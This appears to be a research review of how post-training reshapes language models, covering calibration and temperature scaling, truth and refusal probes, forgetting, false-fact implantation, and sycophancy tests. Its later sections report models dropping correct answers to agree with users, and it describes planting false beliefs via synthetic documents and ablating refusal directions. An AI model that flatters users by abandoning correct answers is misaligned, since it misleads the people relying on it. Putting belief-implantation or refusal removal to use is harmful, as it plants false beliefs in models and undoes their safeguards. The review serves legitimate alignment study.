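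Sharpening only partly fits the thesis that post-training changes behavior mainly where the pretrained model is uncertain. If sharpening multiplies log-odds by 4, the largest increase in probability is 27 points, for an answer that starts at about 67%, while an answer at 50% doesn't change. In log-odds, the change grows with confidence, from 1.2 for an answer at 60% to 8.8 for one at 95%. So if post-training mainly sharpens, its effect on log-odds is largest where the base model was already confident. This increases the lead of confident answers, including wrong ones, which become harder to correct.

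### Which pattern fits the data?

Pure sharpening can't explain the data, because it would leave accuracy unchanged. In the comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues with identical prompts, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Each model's top answer must have changed on at least that share of questions, and on more if some right answers became wrong. Mistral's top answers must also have changed during repeated DPO, because its accuracy fell.

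Overconfidence alone can't show how much of the rest is sharpening, because tilts in random directions also cause it. For example, suppose a calibrated model assigns 60% to its top answer on each of a set of two-option questions. Training then tilts the log-odds of half of these answers up by 2 and half down by 2, regardless of which are right. In the half tilted up, confidence rises to 92% while accuracy stays at 60%. In the other half, the other option becomes the top answer, with 83% confidence and 40% accuracy. Average confidence is now 87% and accuracy 50%. Unlike sharpening, such tilts can also put answers in the wrong order of confidence. A 95% answer tilted down by 2 falls to 72%, below a 60% answer tilted up by 2 to 92%, although the first is still more likely to be right.

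Real tuned models keep some of that order. Among answers with at least 95% confidence, Huang and colleagues found that the exact probability still helped separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral and 0.72 for Qwen. When they measured confidence by agreement between repeated samples, the AUROC was only 0.54 and 0.52. Sharpening could explain this too, since ten samples are too few to distinguish a 99% answer from a 99.9% one.

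In one DPO experiment, the change looks more like a shift in one direction. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was already post-trained. They trained one copy to prefer correct solutions to grade-school math problems and another to prefer accurate verdicts on proposed answers. Each model then solved test problems and judged its own answers as "pass" or "fail".

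The original model flagged 67.8% of its wrong answers. The copy trained on solutions flagged 44.7%, and the copy trained on verdicts flagged 46.3%, even though its training had rewarded catching errors. False alarms on correct answers also fell, from 13.4% to 10.2% for the copy trained on solutions and 4.3% for the copy trained on verdicts. For the copy trained on verdicts, the log-odds of "fail" dropped by 0.9 on wrong answers and by 1.2 on right ones. A uniform shift of about 1 in log-odds toward "pass" would produce roughly this result, whereas sharpening the original rates would have raised the 67.8% rate.

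The samples were small. The models flagged 40 of 59 errors, 21 of 47, and 19 of 41. Each model also judged its own mistakes, so the trained copies may have faced errors that were harder to spot.

### Can one temperature restore calibration?

If training had only sharpened a model, a single temperature would undo it exactly. On MedMCQA, Luo and colleagues chose the temperature that best matched the tuned model's confidence to the base model's, using only questions on which the two models gave the same answer. Adjusting the temperature this way reduced calibration error from 0.149 to 0.046 for the SFT model, from 0.251 to 0.054 for the DPO model, and from 0.252 to 0.060 for the RLVR model. Most of the overconfidence on these questions therefore behaves like sharpening.

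They left out questions on which the two models have different favorites, because no temperature can make the models agree on those. If the base model gives the tuned model's favorite a probability below 25% on a question with four options, the best match is an infinite temperature, which gives every option 25%. Including many such questions makes the fitted temperature too high and the tuned model underconfident.

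Luo and colleagues also fitted a temperature to the correct answers on MMLU, separately for each subject. This lowered the average calibration error of four tuned models from 0.13–0.24 to 0.08–0.10. Some of the remaining error is probably noise, because MMLU has only about 250 test questions per subject, and even a perfectly calibrated model could show an error of around 0.05 on so few.

The best temperature for calibration varies widely. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators and found best values from 2.7 for an OLMo model to 9.0 for a Llama model. These temperatures reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any moderation decisions. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) found a temperature of about 48 for an RLVR model's stated confidence on medical questions, which compressed confidence values between 50% and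 100% into a range from 50% to 62%. This removes most of the overconfidence by making almost every answer look uncertain.

A single temperature may not suit all of one model's outputs. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* that RLHF shifts calibration by different amounts in different contexts. They predicted a separate temperature for each token and improved calibration by 10% to 50% or more over earlier methods. Calibration also differs between answers in the assistant's turn and answers in the user's turn, so a temperature that corrects one will leave the other wrong. Temperature doesn't correct tone either. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), models still favored confident wording over hedges at the highest temperature, and a reward model scored hedged answers lowest.

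### Finding the reversed answers

A post-trained model can regain the base model's calibration and still give different answers. Suppose a base model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 90 right. After training, it gets 10 of those 90 wrong, corrects the 10 it had missed, and still gives every answer 90% confidence. Its reliability curve, calibration error and accuracy stay the same, but 20 confident answers have changed. Calibration studies can therefore show that uncertain answers became confident, as they have for many models, but not whether confident answers changed.

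To find the reversals, researchers would have to put each question to both models in the same format and record the log-odds of the base model's top answer before and after training. If training only sharpened the model, plotting the log-odds after training against those before would give a straight line through zero with a slope above 1. If training shifted all the log-odds by the same amount, the line would have a slope of 1 and move up or down. Any answer whose log-odds fell below zero would have lost its majority, and its position on the horizontal axis would show how confident the base model had been.

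## Probing what models know before and after post-training

Researchers have to track individual facts from the base model to the tuned one to find out whether post-training overturns answers that the base model was sure of. Some compare how the two models represent a fact internally. Others ask both models the same questions and record which answers change from right to wrong.

### Reading a model's internal states

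At each layer, a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the token's activation. Each list is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and related inputs often differ along a consistent direction. To find a direction for truth, a researcher gives the model many true and false statements, averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other. A linear probe then classifies a new statement by how far its activation lies along that direction.

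A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. Researchers therefore also steer the model by adding the probe's direction to its activations, or removing it from them, and check whether the output changes.

Causal tracing locates where in a model a fact affects the answer. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model judge a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and saved its activations. They then had it judge a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France", while replacing a single activation, at one token and one layer, with the saved one. If the verdict moves toward "true", that activation carries information the verdict depends on. Repeating this for every token and layer shows where the model uses the fact.

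### Stored facts and truthfulness

Du and colleagues made such maps for base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used sets of statements about cities, comparisons of numbers, translations from Spanish, and facts from the fine-tuning data. For Llama, the correlation between base and tuned maps ranged from 0.98 to 0.998 across the sets. For Mistral it was at least 0.97, except on negated translations, where one fine-tuned model labeled most of the false statements true and the method failed.

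These correlations compare where models use a fact, but not how strongly they use it. The researchers rescaled each map to its own range and set the lower half of the values to zero, so two maps would match even if every effect in one were half as large as in the other.

When they moved activations between models, those from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but those from the tuned model often failed in the base model. Post-training had evidently added new ways of representing facts while leaving the old ones usable.

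The truth direction also carried over from the base model to the tuned models. On the tuned models, the accuracy of a probe built on the base version of Llama was within 4 percentage points of that of the models' own probes. On statements about cities, it classified 81% correctly in the base model and 96% in the Instruct model, so truth was easier to detect after post-training. Steering with the base model's direction also changed the tuned models' verdicts about as well as steering with their own directions.

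The statements were simple, and the models presumably knew most of them well, so this is good evidence that ordinary post-training preserves facts that models know well. It is weaker evidence about what happens under a flawed reward, because ordinary post-training does not reward a model for denying that Paris is in France. A truth direction is also an average over hundreds of statements, so it can stay the same even if the model's representation of particular statements switches between true and false.

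Du and colleagues also examined whether entropy neurons explain the overconfidence that calibration studies find in tuned models. These neurons scale all of a model's logits up or down, much as temperature does. The base and tuned versions of each model shared eight to ten of their ten clearest entropy neurons, with nearly the same weights. The researchers conclude that these neurons don't explain the change in confidence. That seems a little too strong, since they compared only the weights, and the same neurons could be more active in one version than in the other.

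### Refusal: undecided or reversed?

Refusing dangerous requests is a harder test of the claim that confident behavior survives post-training, because developers deliberately train models to refuse. Du and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful requests. The base version refused 21%, a version with only SFT refused 99%, and Meta's Instruct version refused 98%.

Some base models already refuse many harmful requests. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, tested Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and their chat versions refused 90%. Both averaged 3% refusals on harmless requests.

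The 48% is the share of requests that the base model refused, not its probability of refusing a given request, so it doesn't show that the model was undecided. The researchers always took the most likely next token, so each request got one fixed reply. A base model that was certain to refuse half the requests and answer the other half would score about the same as one that was almost evenly split on every request. The rise to 90% implies that the reply changed to a refusal on at least 42% of requests, and on at least 77% for Llama 3.1. Neither study measured how strongly the base model had favored its original reply.

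In a follow-up test reported in the discussion of the post, the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only the labels "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt began with a short description of a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, though often by claiming not to understand. The description can hardly have changed what the model knew about explosives. It specified who was speaking, which fits the account by Marks and colleagues in which a base model has a probability distribution over characters. On that account, the result hints that the base model was uncertain who was speaking but fairly certain how each kind of speaker would reply, and that training removed the uncertainty about the speaker.

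Contaminated data could also explain some of the refusals. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 postdate ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may include its refusals. Gemma's developers had also filtered out unsafe text. LLaMA 1's pretraining text predates ChatGPT, yet the model still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, quite unlike those of its chat version.

Refusal also has a direction in activation space, which researchers find by subtracting average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. Unlike the truth direction, it transferred poorly from base to tuned models. Removing the Instruct model's own direction cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction cut it only to 95%. Adding the Instruct model's direction made it refuse every harmless request, whereas adding the base model's made it refuse 8%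 of them.

There were exceptions. The base direction made the SFT version of Llama refuse 85% of harmless requests. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, removing the base direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%, not far from the 4% reached with the chat model's own direction. Du and colleagues count the Qwen result among the unsuccessful transfers, which understates the effect.

Transfer from chat models to base models works better. Kissane and colleagues used a direction from the chat model to induce refusals in base models, and in Qwen and Gemma they could also suppress refusals. They conclude that chat training strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

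How researchers extract the direction probably explains part of the asymmetry. In an Instruct model, harmful and harmless requests differ both in topic and in whether the model is about to refuse. In a base model that refuses 21% of harmful requests, the same subtraction captures mostly topic. Truth is different because predicting ordinary text already requires distinguishing true statements from false ones, and post-training puts little pressure on the model to change how it does this.

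Post-training reversed many of the base model's replies, but refusal doesn't show what preference optimization can do to confident behavior, because SFT alone reached 99% refusal. A developer who then applies preference optimization starts from a reference model that already refuses.

### Which answers go from right to wrong

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after a stage of training. They counted how many questions went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, rather than comparing average accuracy.

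Most of the tests were multiple-choice, so some changes come from guessing. The researchers assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. If its initial accuracy is A, lucky guesses make up (1−A)/(k−1) of all questions, which is 10% for a model that gets 70% right with four options. They multiply this by the error rate after training to estimate how many questions go from right to wrong because of guessing. If accuracy is still 70%, the estimate is 3% of all questions, which they subtract from the observed share that went from right to wrong.

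This correction looks too small. A model that doesn't know an answer before training often doesn't know it afterward either, and then it misses the question 75% of the time rather than 30%. If the model guessed on the same questions both times, luck alone would turn 7.5% of all answers from right to wrong, and the corrected figure would show a loss of 4.5% even though the model's knowledge hadn't changed. This problem affects a second measure in the paper less, because that measure counts only questions on which two separate runs agreed, both before and after training. Guessing would add only about 2% to it in the same example. Both measures showed the same overall pattern.

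The table gives corrected figures for some of the models, as a share of questions averaged over subject areas.

| Training | Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Qwen 2.5 3B | 8.5% | 10.5% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen 2.5 32B | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Reasoning training from a base model | QwQ 32B | 5.4% | 10.3% |
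| Reasoning training on few examples | LIMO v1 32B | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| Reasoning training on much code | Nemotron 7B | 17.7% | 6.7% |
| Reasoning training on much mathematics | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Average accuracy hides most of these changes. Llama 3.1 8B scored nearly the same before and after instruction tuning, yet more than a fifth of its answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Large amounts of narrow training did the most damage.

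The survival claim would gain support if models mainly lost answers in which the base model had low confidence. The study doesn't sort questions by that confidence, so its evidence is indirect. Larger models lost less of what they knew. After instruction tuning, the 3B version of Qwen 2.5 Coder lost 27% of the answers it had known, and the 32B version lost 12%. This could be because larger models are more confident in their answers, but they differ in other ways too. The measure based on two runs shows that some of the lost answers had been the same in both runs. But a model that gives an answer 70% of the time will often repeat it in a second run, so agreement between two runs doesn't establish the 95% or 99% confidence at issue.

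The size of the loss also varied with the kind of question. Llama's largest loss, 25 points out of 79, was in the Culture category, which has only two tasks, recommending movies and understanding sentences about sports. It lost 8 points out of 65 in the liberal arts and 6 out of 46 in science and technology, where the questions depend more on learned facts.

Some of the measured losses reflect the format of the answers rather than lost knowledge. Models trained heavily on code sometimes put the answer inside a Python program, or answered with a number when the question asked for a letter. The researchers had another language model extract the answers, which reduced the outliers but left the trends unchanged. The prompts also differed, with worked examples for base models and instructions for tuned models. Harmon and colleagues therefore caution that their measure may reflect a failure to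 draw out knowledge that the model still has.

### Why imitation and reinforcement learning should differ

Theory predicts that imitation makes models forget more than reinforcement learning does. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyzes a model with an old behavior and a new one. Let w be the share of its outputs that show the old behavior, and suppose that no output shows both.

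Imitation training on examples of the new behavior alone adds −ln(1−w) to the loss, where w is the probability of the old behavior. This term is smallest when w is zero, so the optimum drops the old behavior completely, however well the model had learned it. If one parameter sets the log-odds of w, the log-odds fall at a rate proportional to w, so imitation lowers them fastest when the old behavior is most dominant. Reducing the old behavior to 50% takes only 1.8 times as long from 99% as from 90%. With a plain policy gradient that rewards the new behavior, it takes about 8 times as long from 99% as from 90%, because a model that starts at 99% rarely produces the new behavior, so there is little to reward.

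The reinforcement learning in their analysis is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on its own current outputs. It moves the model toward a target distribution that contains the old behavior in some share a. The part of the loss that depends on w is then

w·ln(w/a) + (1−w)·ln((1−w)/(1−a))

and this is smallest when w equals a. The old behavior survives because the target includes it.

But in RLHF the reward helps to set the target. An old behavior that earns the same reward as the new one keeps its share of the probability. If the reward instead lowers the old behavior's log-odds by 6, its target share falls from 99% to 20%, and on-policy training moves the model toward that target. The theory therefore explains why reinforcement learning should preserve behavior that the reward doesn't affect, but gives no reason to expect it to preserve behavior that the reward disfavors. The paper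 also shows that under TTT-Discover, a recent method, the old behavior can vanish entirely if the penalty for leaving the reference model is too weak.

Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between reasoning models trained by SFT and by reinforcement learning. They suggest this is because both kinds of model trained on similar problems and the range of the data matters more than the loss. Another reason is that the theory describes two behaviors competing for the same probability, which doesn't happen when a model is trained on algebra and tested on history. Any forgetting in that case happens because both subjects share the same weights. The two groups of models also differed in size and starting point, which could hide a moderate effect.

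Mixing old examples into the new data, known as replay, changes the optimum of imitation training. If 10% of the examples show the old behavior, a model at the optimum shows it 10% of the time.

### Teaching a model new facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on an equal mix of facts it already knew and facts it probably didn't. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and once it had learned them, it was more prone to hallucinate, or state falsehoods. If post-training acted mainly where a model is undecided, the unknown facts should have been the easiest to teach.

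"Undecided" covers two situations here. A model may split its probability evenly between two rivers, giving each 50%. If it has no information about who founded a small company, it may instead spread its probability over 10,000 names, so the right one starts at 0.01%, or about −9 in log-odds. Entropy is high in both cases, but in the second the right answer is as unlikely as one the model rules out.

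*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on facts about new individuals quickly reduced performance on individuals the model had learned about in pretraining, while the model learned the new facts more slowly. Replay only partly helped. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work that found one likely mechanism, in which newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. This is evidence against the claim that SFT changes behavior mainly where the pretrained model is uncertain, since performance fell on facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

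### Implanting false facts

Teaching a model something false tests more directly whether its knowledge survives, because the training opposes what the model knows. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not*, using synthetic document fine-tuning. They had a language model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take a false claim for granted. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages, using the same kind of loss as in pretraining.

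Researchers implanted 24 false facts in models, one at a time, ranging from invented recent events to violations of basic science. The models relied on the plausible ones in coding tasks and rough estimates, and defended them over four turns of argument with another model. Warning the models that they had just been trained on something false changed this only slightly. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were much more fragile.

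The internal evidence is mostly consistent with this. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The exceptions were the most blatant implanted claims. The researchers then trained stricter probes on Llama 3.1 8B to separate implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. These detected all the technical and scientific falsehoods but missed three of the five invented events dated before the model's training cutoff and all of those dated after it. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim, since the probes may have responded to some oddity of the synthetic documents.

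Firmly held knowledge does seem to resist change, as the idea of a lead would suggest, but this may also be because it is connected to other knowledge. A false law of gravity conflicts with many facts the model has learned about orbits and tides, whereas an invented decision by a golfer conflicts with almost nothing. The documents leave most of the facts about orbits and tides in place, so the model can still use them to infer the true law.

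Resistance to false facts was also partial. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. After training on documents that said cakes are usually baked at 450°F, Qwen3-32B recalled in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. Larger models absorbed the implanted facts at least as deeply as smaller ones, which fits poorly with the view that prior knowledge protects a model against false facts.

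A model can even learn to assert false facts it never trained on. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents, each preceded by a special tag containing the fact it was about. They then put new false facts in the tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that agreed with the false fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. No training document had argued against the truths that these answers denied. The model had learned a general habit of treating tagged statements as its own knowledge, and this habit overrode individual facts.

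To check whether the model internally represented the claims as false, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they make more likely. When the prompt contained a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the original model but hardly did after training. Even so, the model gave up its claims under repeated questioning more readily than models trained on documents about a single fact, and claims that contradict basic knowledge were again among the weakest.

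### Knowledge kept and knowledge stated

Probes alone can't show whether a tuned model has lost a fact. When Slocum and colleagues asserted a false claim in the system prompt, without changing the model's weights, ordinary truth probes classified the claim as true and the real fact as false. Yet the model often returned to the truth when challenged. The probes had detected what the model was treating as true in that conversation.

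A wrong answer is just as ambiguous, as shown by the code models that didn't answer with a letter. The model may have lost the fact, or it may retain the fact without stating it. One way to tell is to test the fact in several ways, such as with a direct question, a calculation that depends on it, and a text to check for errors. Another is to retrain the model briefly on different material and see whether the old answers return. Dierking and colleagues did something similar for cultural values, and a short round of training restored an ability that one-sided SFT had suppressed. If training on a few examples about other facts restores an answer, the model had kept the knowledge and post-training had changed only what it said.

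## Tests of answers under user pressure

A model can retain a fact and still abandon the correct answer when a user disagrees. In a sycophancy test, the user contradicts the model without offering evidence, and researchers record whether the model changes its answer. Raters tend to favor agreement, which is a known flaw in rewards based on their judgments. These tests show how that flaw affects answers the model gives with more or less certainty. Researchers can also run the tests on base models, though the results conflicted for years.

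### Are base models sycophantic?

In 2022, Perez and colleagues gave models questions on which people disagree, each preceded by a short biography in which the user took a side. Large pretrained models already tended to side with the user, and RLHF neither strengthened nor weakened the tendency. The researchers were not surprised that pretrained models did this, since pretraining text includes discussion sites where people with similar views talk to each other. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist put one set of these questions to OpenAI's base models and found little or no tendency to side with the user. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly did so. Also in 2023, Wei and colleagues found that Google's larger PaLM base models tended to side with the user, and did so more after instruction tuning.

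If a base model already has a high probability of agreeing with users, preference optimization needs to raise that probability only slightly. If it doesn't, post-training must have created the tendency to agree, perhaps by overriding answers the base model would have kept.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that the literature has confused deferring to a claim in the same prompt as the question with dropping an answer the model has already given. They tested 13 models from five lineages, each consisting of a base model and the models trained from it: four stages of OLMo-2 7B, three stages of Tülu 3 8B, and the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They found that every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, while the tendency to drop an answer after a simple objection came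 mostly from post-training.

This explains why studies of single prompts and studies of conversations disagree. It doesn't explain why nostalgebraist's result differs from that of Perez and colleagues, since both used the same kind of prompt. Those results presumably differ because the models were different.

### Lead, push and flip

Most sycophancy studies report how often models change their answers. Yao and colleagues separate two quantities that this rate combines. The lead is the log-odds of the model's answer over the user's suggestion when the question appears alone. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. A flip, in which the suggested answer becomes the model's most likely answer, requires a push at least as large as the lead.

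Suppose a base model gives the right answer a lead of 1.5 in log-odds over a wrong one, so the right answer's probability is 82% if there are only two options. A user suggests the wrong answer, which reduces the lead by 2, to −0.5. The right answer falls to 38%, and the model switches to the wrong one. After post-training, the lead is 6, and the same suggestion reduces it by 4, to 2. The right answer falls only from 99.8% to 88%, so the model doesn't switch, even though the suggestion reduced the lead by twice as much.

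A push is to a prompt what a tilt is to training: a shift in log-odds whose visible effect depends on the starting point.

To measure these quantities, Yao and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions and read the probabilities of the option letters just before the model answered. They compared these probabilities with and without one added sentence, such as "I think the answer is B". They mainly used questions that a model got right without the added sentence, and the sentence they added named a wrong option. For each model, they sorted these questions by lead into five equal groups.

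### A suggestion in the same prompt

When a user suggested a wrong answer to an MMLU question by writing "I think the answer is X", tuned models switched to X on 12% to 52% of the questions they answered correctly without the suggestion, but on only a few percent of the fifth with the firmest answers. Firm answers survived mainly because they started with a larger lead over X, not because the suggestion shifted them less. The lead was several times larger for a model's firmest answers than for its least firm ones, while the shift toward X differed by at most a factor of two or three.

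A larger lead protects an answer from user pressure, as the thesis predicts, but it also makes wrong answers harder to correct. Post-training raised the median lead by a factor of about 2 to 20, depending on the lineage and the dataset, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four datasets. Released models therefore changed their answers less often than their base models did, though they were no less responsive to the suggestion.

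Some lineages became more responsive to suggestions after post-training. Yao and colleagues compared each suggestion with a sentence that merely mentioned an option, such as "One of the listed options is B". In the base models, a user's opinion or a professor's statement added about 1 to the push of a bare mention. It added between 2 and 4 in the released versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but changed little in the Llama lineages. The change is hard to see in flip rates because the leads that a suggestion has to overcome also grew.

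Mentioning an answer letter without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. Much of the apparent deference in a single prompt may occur only because a letter becomes more likely when it has recently appeared.

The base models also already distinguished between sources, and post-training strengthened or weakened their rankings but seldom reversed them. The researchers picked ten pairs of sources, such as a professor and a stranger who is almost always wrong, and checked whether each base model ranked each pair in the same order as its post-trained version. Across lineages and datasets, the two models agreed in 196 of 200 cases.

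### A reply after the model has answered

In conversation, a model's certainty did much less to keep its answer from changing. Yao and colleagues let each model answer and then sent a reply, using a chat format even for the base models. They had to leave out OLMo-2's base model because it stopped answering with a letter.

One user reply was a bare objection: "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Except on Qwen2.5's less certain answers, the three remaining base models dropped at most 20% of their correct answers at any level of certainty, and they dropped almost none of their most certain fifth. The tuned models dropped more than half of their least certain answers, and Llama 3.1 Instruct dropped nearly all of them. On the most certain fifth, the tuned models dropped between 6% and 52%. Every tuned model therefore gave in less often when it was more certain, but only Mistral Instruct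 kept its most certain answers about as well as the base models did.

The other reply, "I think the answer is X," named a wrong answer. Tuned models adopted it on 61% to 100% of the questions they knew, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. For most of these models, the firmness of the reply made little difference.

| Model | Share of its firmest fifth of correct answers replaced by the user's |
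|---|---|
| OLMo-2 after SFT, after DPO and at release | all |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct and Mistral Instruct | nearly all |
| Tülu 3 after SFT, after DPO and at release | a third to three quarters |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | about a quarter |
| Llama 3.1 base | about half |
| Mistral base | none |

Qwen2.5 Instruct is the exception. It gave up nearly all its least firm answers but kept about three quarters of its firmest, a larger share than its base model kept. Post-training can therefore produce a model that is still more likely to keep the answers it is more certain of when a user pushes back, though Yao and colleagues can't identify which part of Qwen's post-training is responsible.

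The paper concludes that post-trained models give up answers at a rate unrelated to firmness. This holds for OLMo-2, Llama 3.1 Instruct and Mistral Instruct when the user names an alternative. It doesn't hold for Qwen2.5 Instruct, or when the user objects without naming an alternative. Post-training also doesn't explain all of the compliance, since Llama 3.1's base model adopted the user's alternative about half the time at every level of certainty.

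These results weigh against the claim that confident behavior survives post-training. When the user proposed a different answer, Mistral's base model kept the answers it was most confident in, while the tuned version abandoned nearly all of its most confident answers. The two sets don't contain exactly the same questions, and a count of flips doesn't measure how probable each reply was. Even so, a small shift toward agreement could hardly produce such a large difference. The change looks more like the model learned a general rule that the user's proposed answer is right, regardless of what the model knows about the question.

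However, preference optimization may not be the cause, because in both the Tülu 3 and OLMo-2 lineages it started from a reference model that already changed its answers under pressure. In the Tülu 3 lineage, the SFT model changed its answers most often after the bare objection, and DPO reduced the rate at every level of certainty. In OLMo-2 the rate rose at each stage, but the SFT model replaced all its firmest answers.

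The models in this study were small and answered with a single letter, so they could not check their work. The researchers also tested larger versions of Llama and Qwen, but only with suggestions in the prompt.

### Frontier models and moral verdicts

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most of their material was 240 short accounts in which a narrator describes an action. The model judges whether the action is morally wrong or acceptable. They sampled each model's verdict 21 times to see how settled it was. They then replayed one of the model's own answers, added a single line from the user, and asked for a final verdict. They also ran the replay without the user's line, and measured the line's effect as the difference between the two flip rates.

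For ten of the models, they compared accounts on which all 21 verdicts agreed with accounts on which at least four dissented. When the user favored the opposite verdict and said "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident", the effect on the flip rate was 39.7 percentage points larger on the divided accounts. When the user said "I don't think your answer is right", it was 36.5 points larger. In the extreme case of Claude Sonnet 5, the user's opinion raised the flip rate by 91.7 points on the ten accounts where the model's verdicts were divided and by 17.5 points where they were unanimous.

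Opinions had a far larger effect on each uncertain verdict, but each model's verdicts were unanimous on between 175 and 223 of the 240 accounts, so small effects on those accounts added up. The unanimous accounts supplied 53% to 61% of the total effect in the three models most swayed by opinions, Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.6 Luna.

In one published transcript, a narrator poured water on an open wound to clean it. Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 samples, and again when asked for its final verdict without pressure. When the user said they were fairly confident that it was wrong, the model answered "wrong".

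Twenty-one matching samples are weak evidence of certainty. A model that gives a verdict 95% of the time will produce 21 in a row about a third of the time, and Huang and Zhang note that such a run is compatible with a minority probability as high as 13%. The run can't distinguish 95% from 99.99%, a difference of more than 6 in log-odds. Some of the flips in the "certain" group may therefore come from verdicts the model only modestly favored. The gap of about 40 points also doesn't show that the models gave the user's opinion more weight when they were unsure, since the same shift in log-odds on every question could produce it.

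Claude Opus 5 almost never changed its verdicts in response to these lines, even where its samples were divided. GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers tested separately, changed 2 of 24,000 verdicts when they replayed its first answer. Uncertainty therefore doesn't always make a model yield, and something in the training of these two models made them keep an answer they had already given, regardless of its lead.

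The kind of pressure mattered too. How much an opposing opinion moved a model, relative to the others, barely predicted how much a plain challenge would. GPT-5 mini shifted by 38.1 points under the opinion and 4.7 under the challenge, while Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted by 13.1 and 21.7. If uncertainty alone determined which models yield, the two rankings should have been similar.

Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where changing an answer can correct it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to pressure by working the problem again. It showed calculations in 15% of its replies without pressure and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite objections, and 85% to 94% of those recalculations reached the right side. Recalculating can therefore protect a correct answer regardless of how strongly the model favored it at first. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without recalculating, and when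 given an opposing opinion it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones.

### Facts that hold and facts that don't

Questions whose answers a model can easily check are the best case for the thesis. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) held four-turn conversations with eight current models, with reasoning turned off. After the model's first answer, the user pushed one answer three times. On questions with a known solution, the answer the user pushed was always wrong. They counted how often the model's last reply endorsed that answer, leaving out conversations in which the model had endorsed it from the start.

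| Kind of question | Conversations in which the model ended up endorsing the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Common and clinical facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzle, one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzle, 4 to 16 clues needed to refute the user | 29.7% |
| Quantity that nobody has measured | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | 13.1% |
| Personal choice | 77.0% |

The puzzles came in pairs with identical clues but different questions, so the gap between them is explained by how hard the user's answer was to check. When refuting that answer took 12 or 16 clues, the models gave in 48% of the time. Ability made an even larger difference. On the harder puzzles, models conceded in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't. At maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved nearly all the hard puzzles and never conceded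 on them.

These figures support the idea that a better-informed model is harder to mislead. Sonnet 5, for example, was among the models most easily swayed on moral verdicts but almost never abandoned a fact. The facts were probably easy for models of this size, though, and Yang and colleagues attribute part of the resistance to training rather than knowledge. On quantities that nobody has measured, Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5 never asserted the user's figure, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 35.6% of conversations. Some models have evidently learned not to make up numbers under pressure, and similar training could account for some of their firmness about facts.

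Several differences could explain the contrast with the small models that replaced all their firmest answers. The models that Yang and colleagues tested were newer and much larger, could write full replies, and answered different questions. When they rejected the user's answer on easy puzzles, they often included the clue that ruled it out, which a model limited to one letter can't do.

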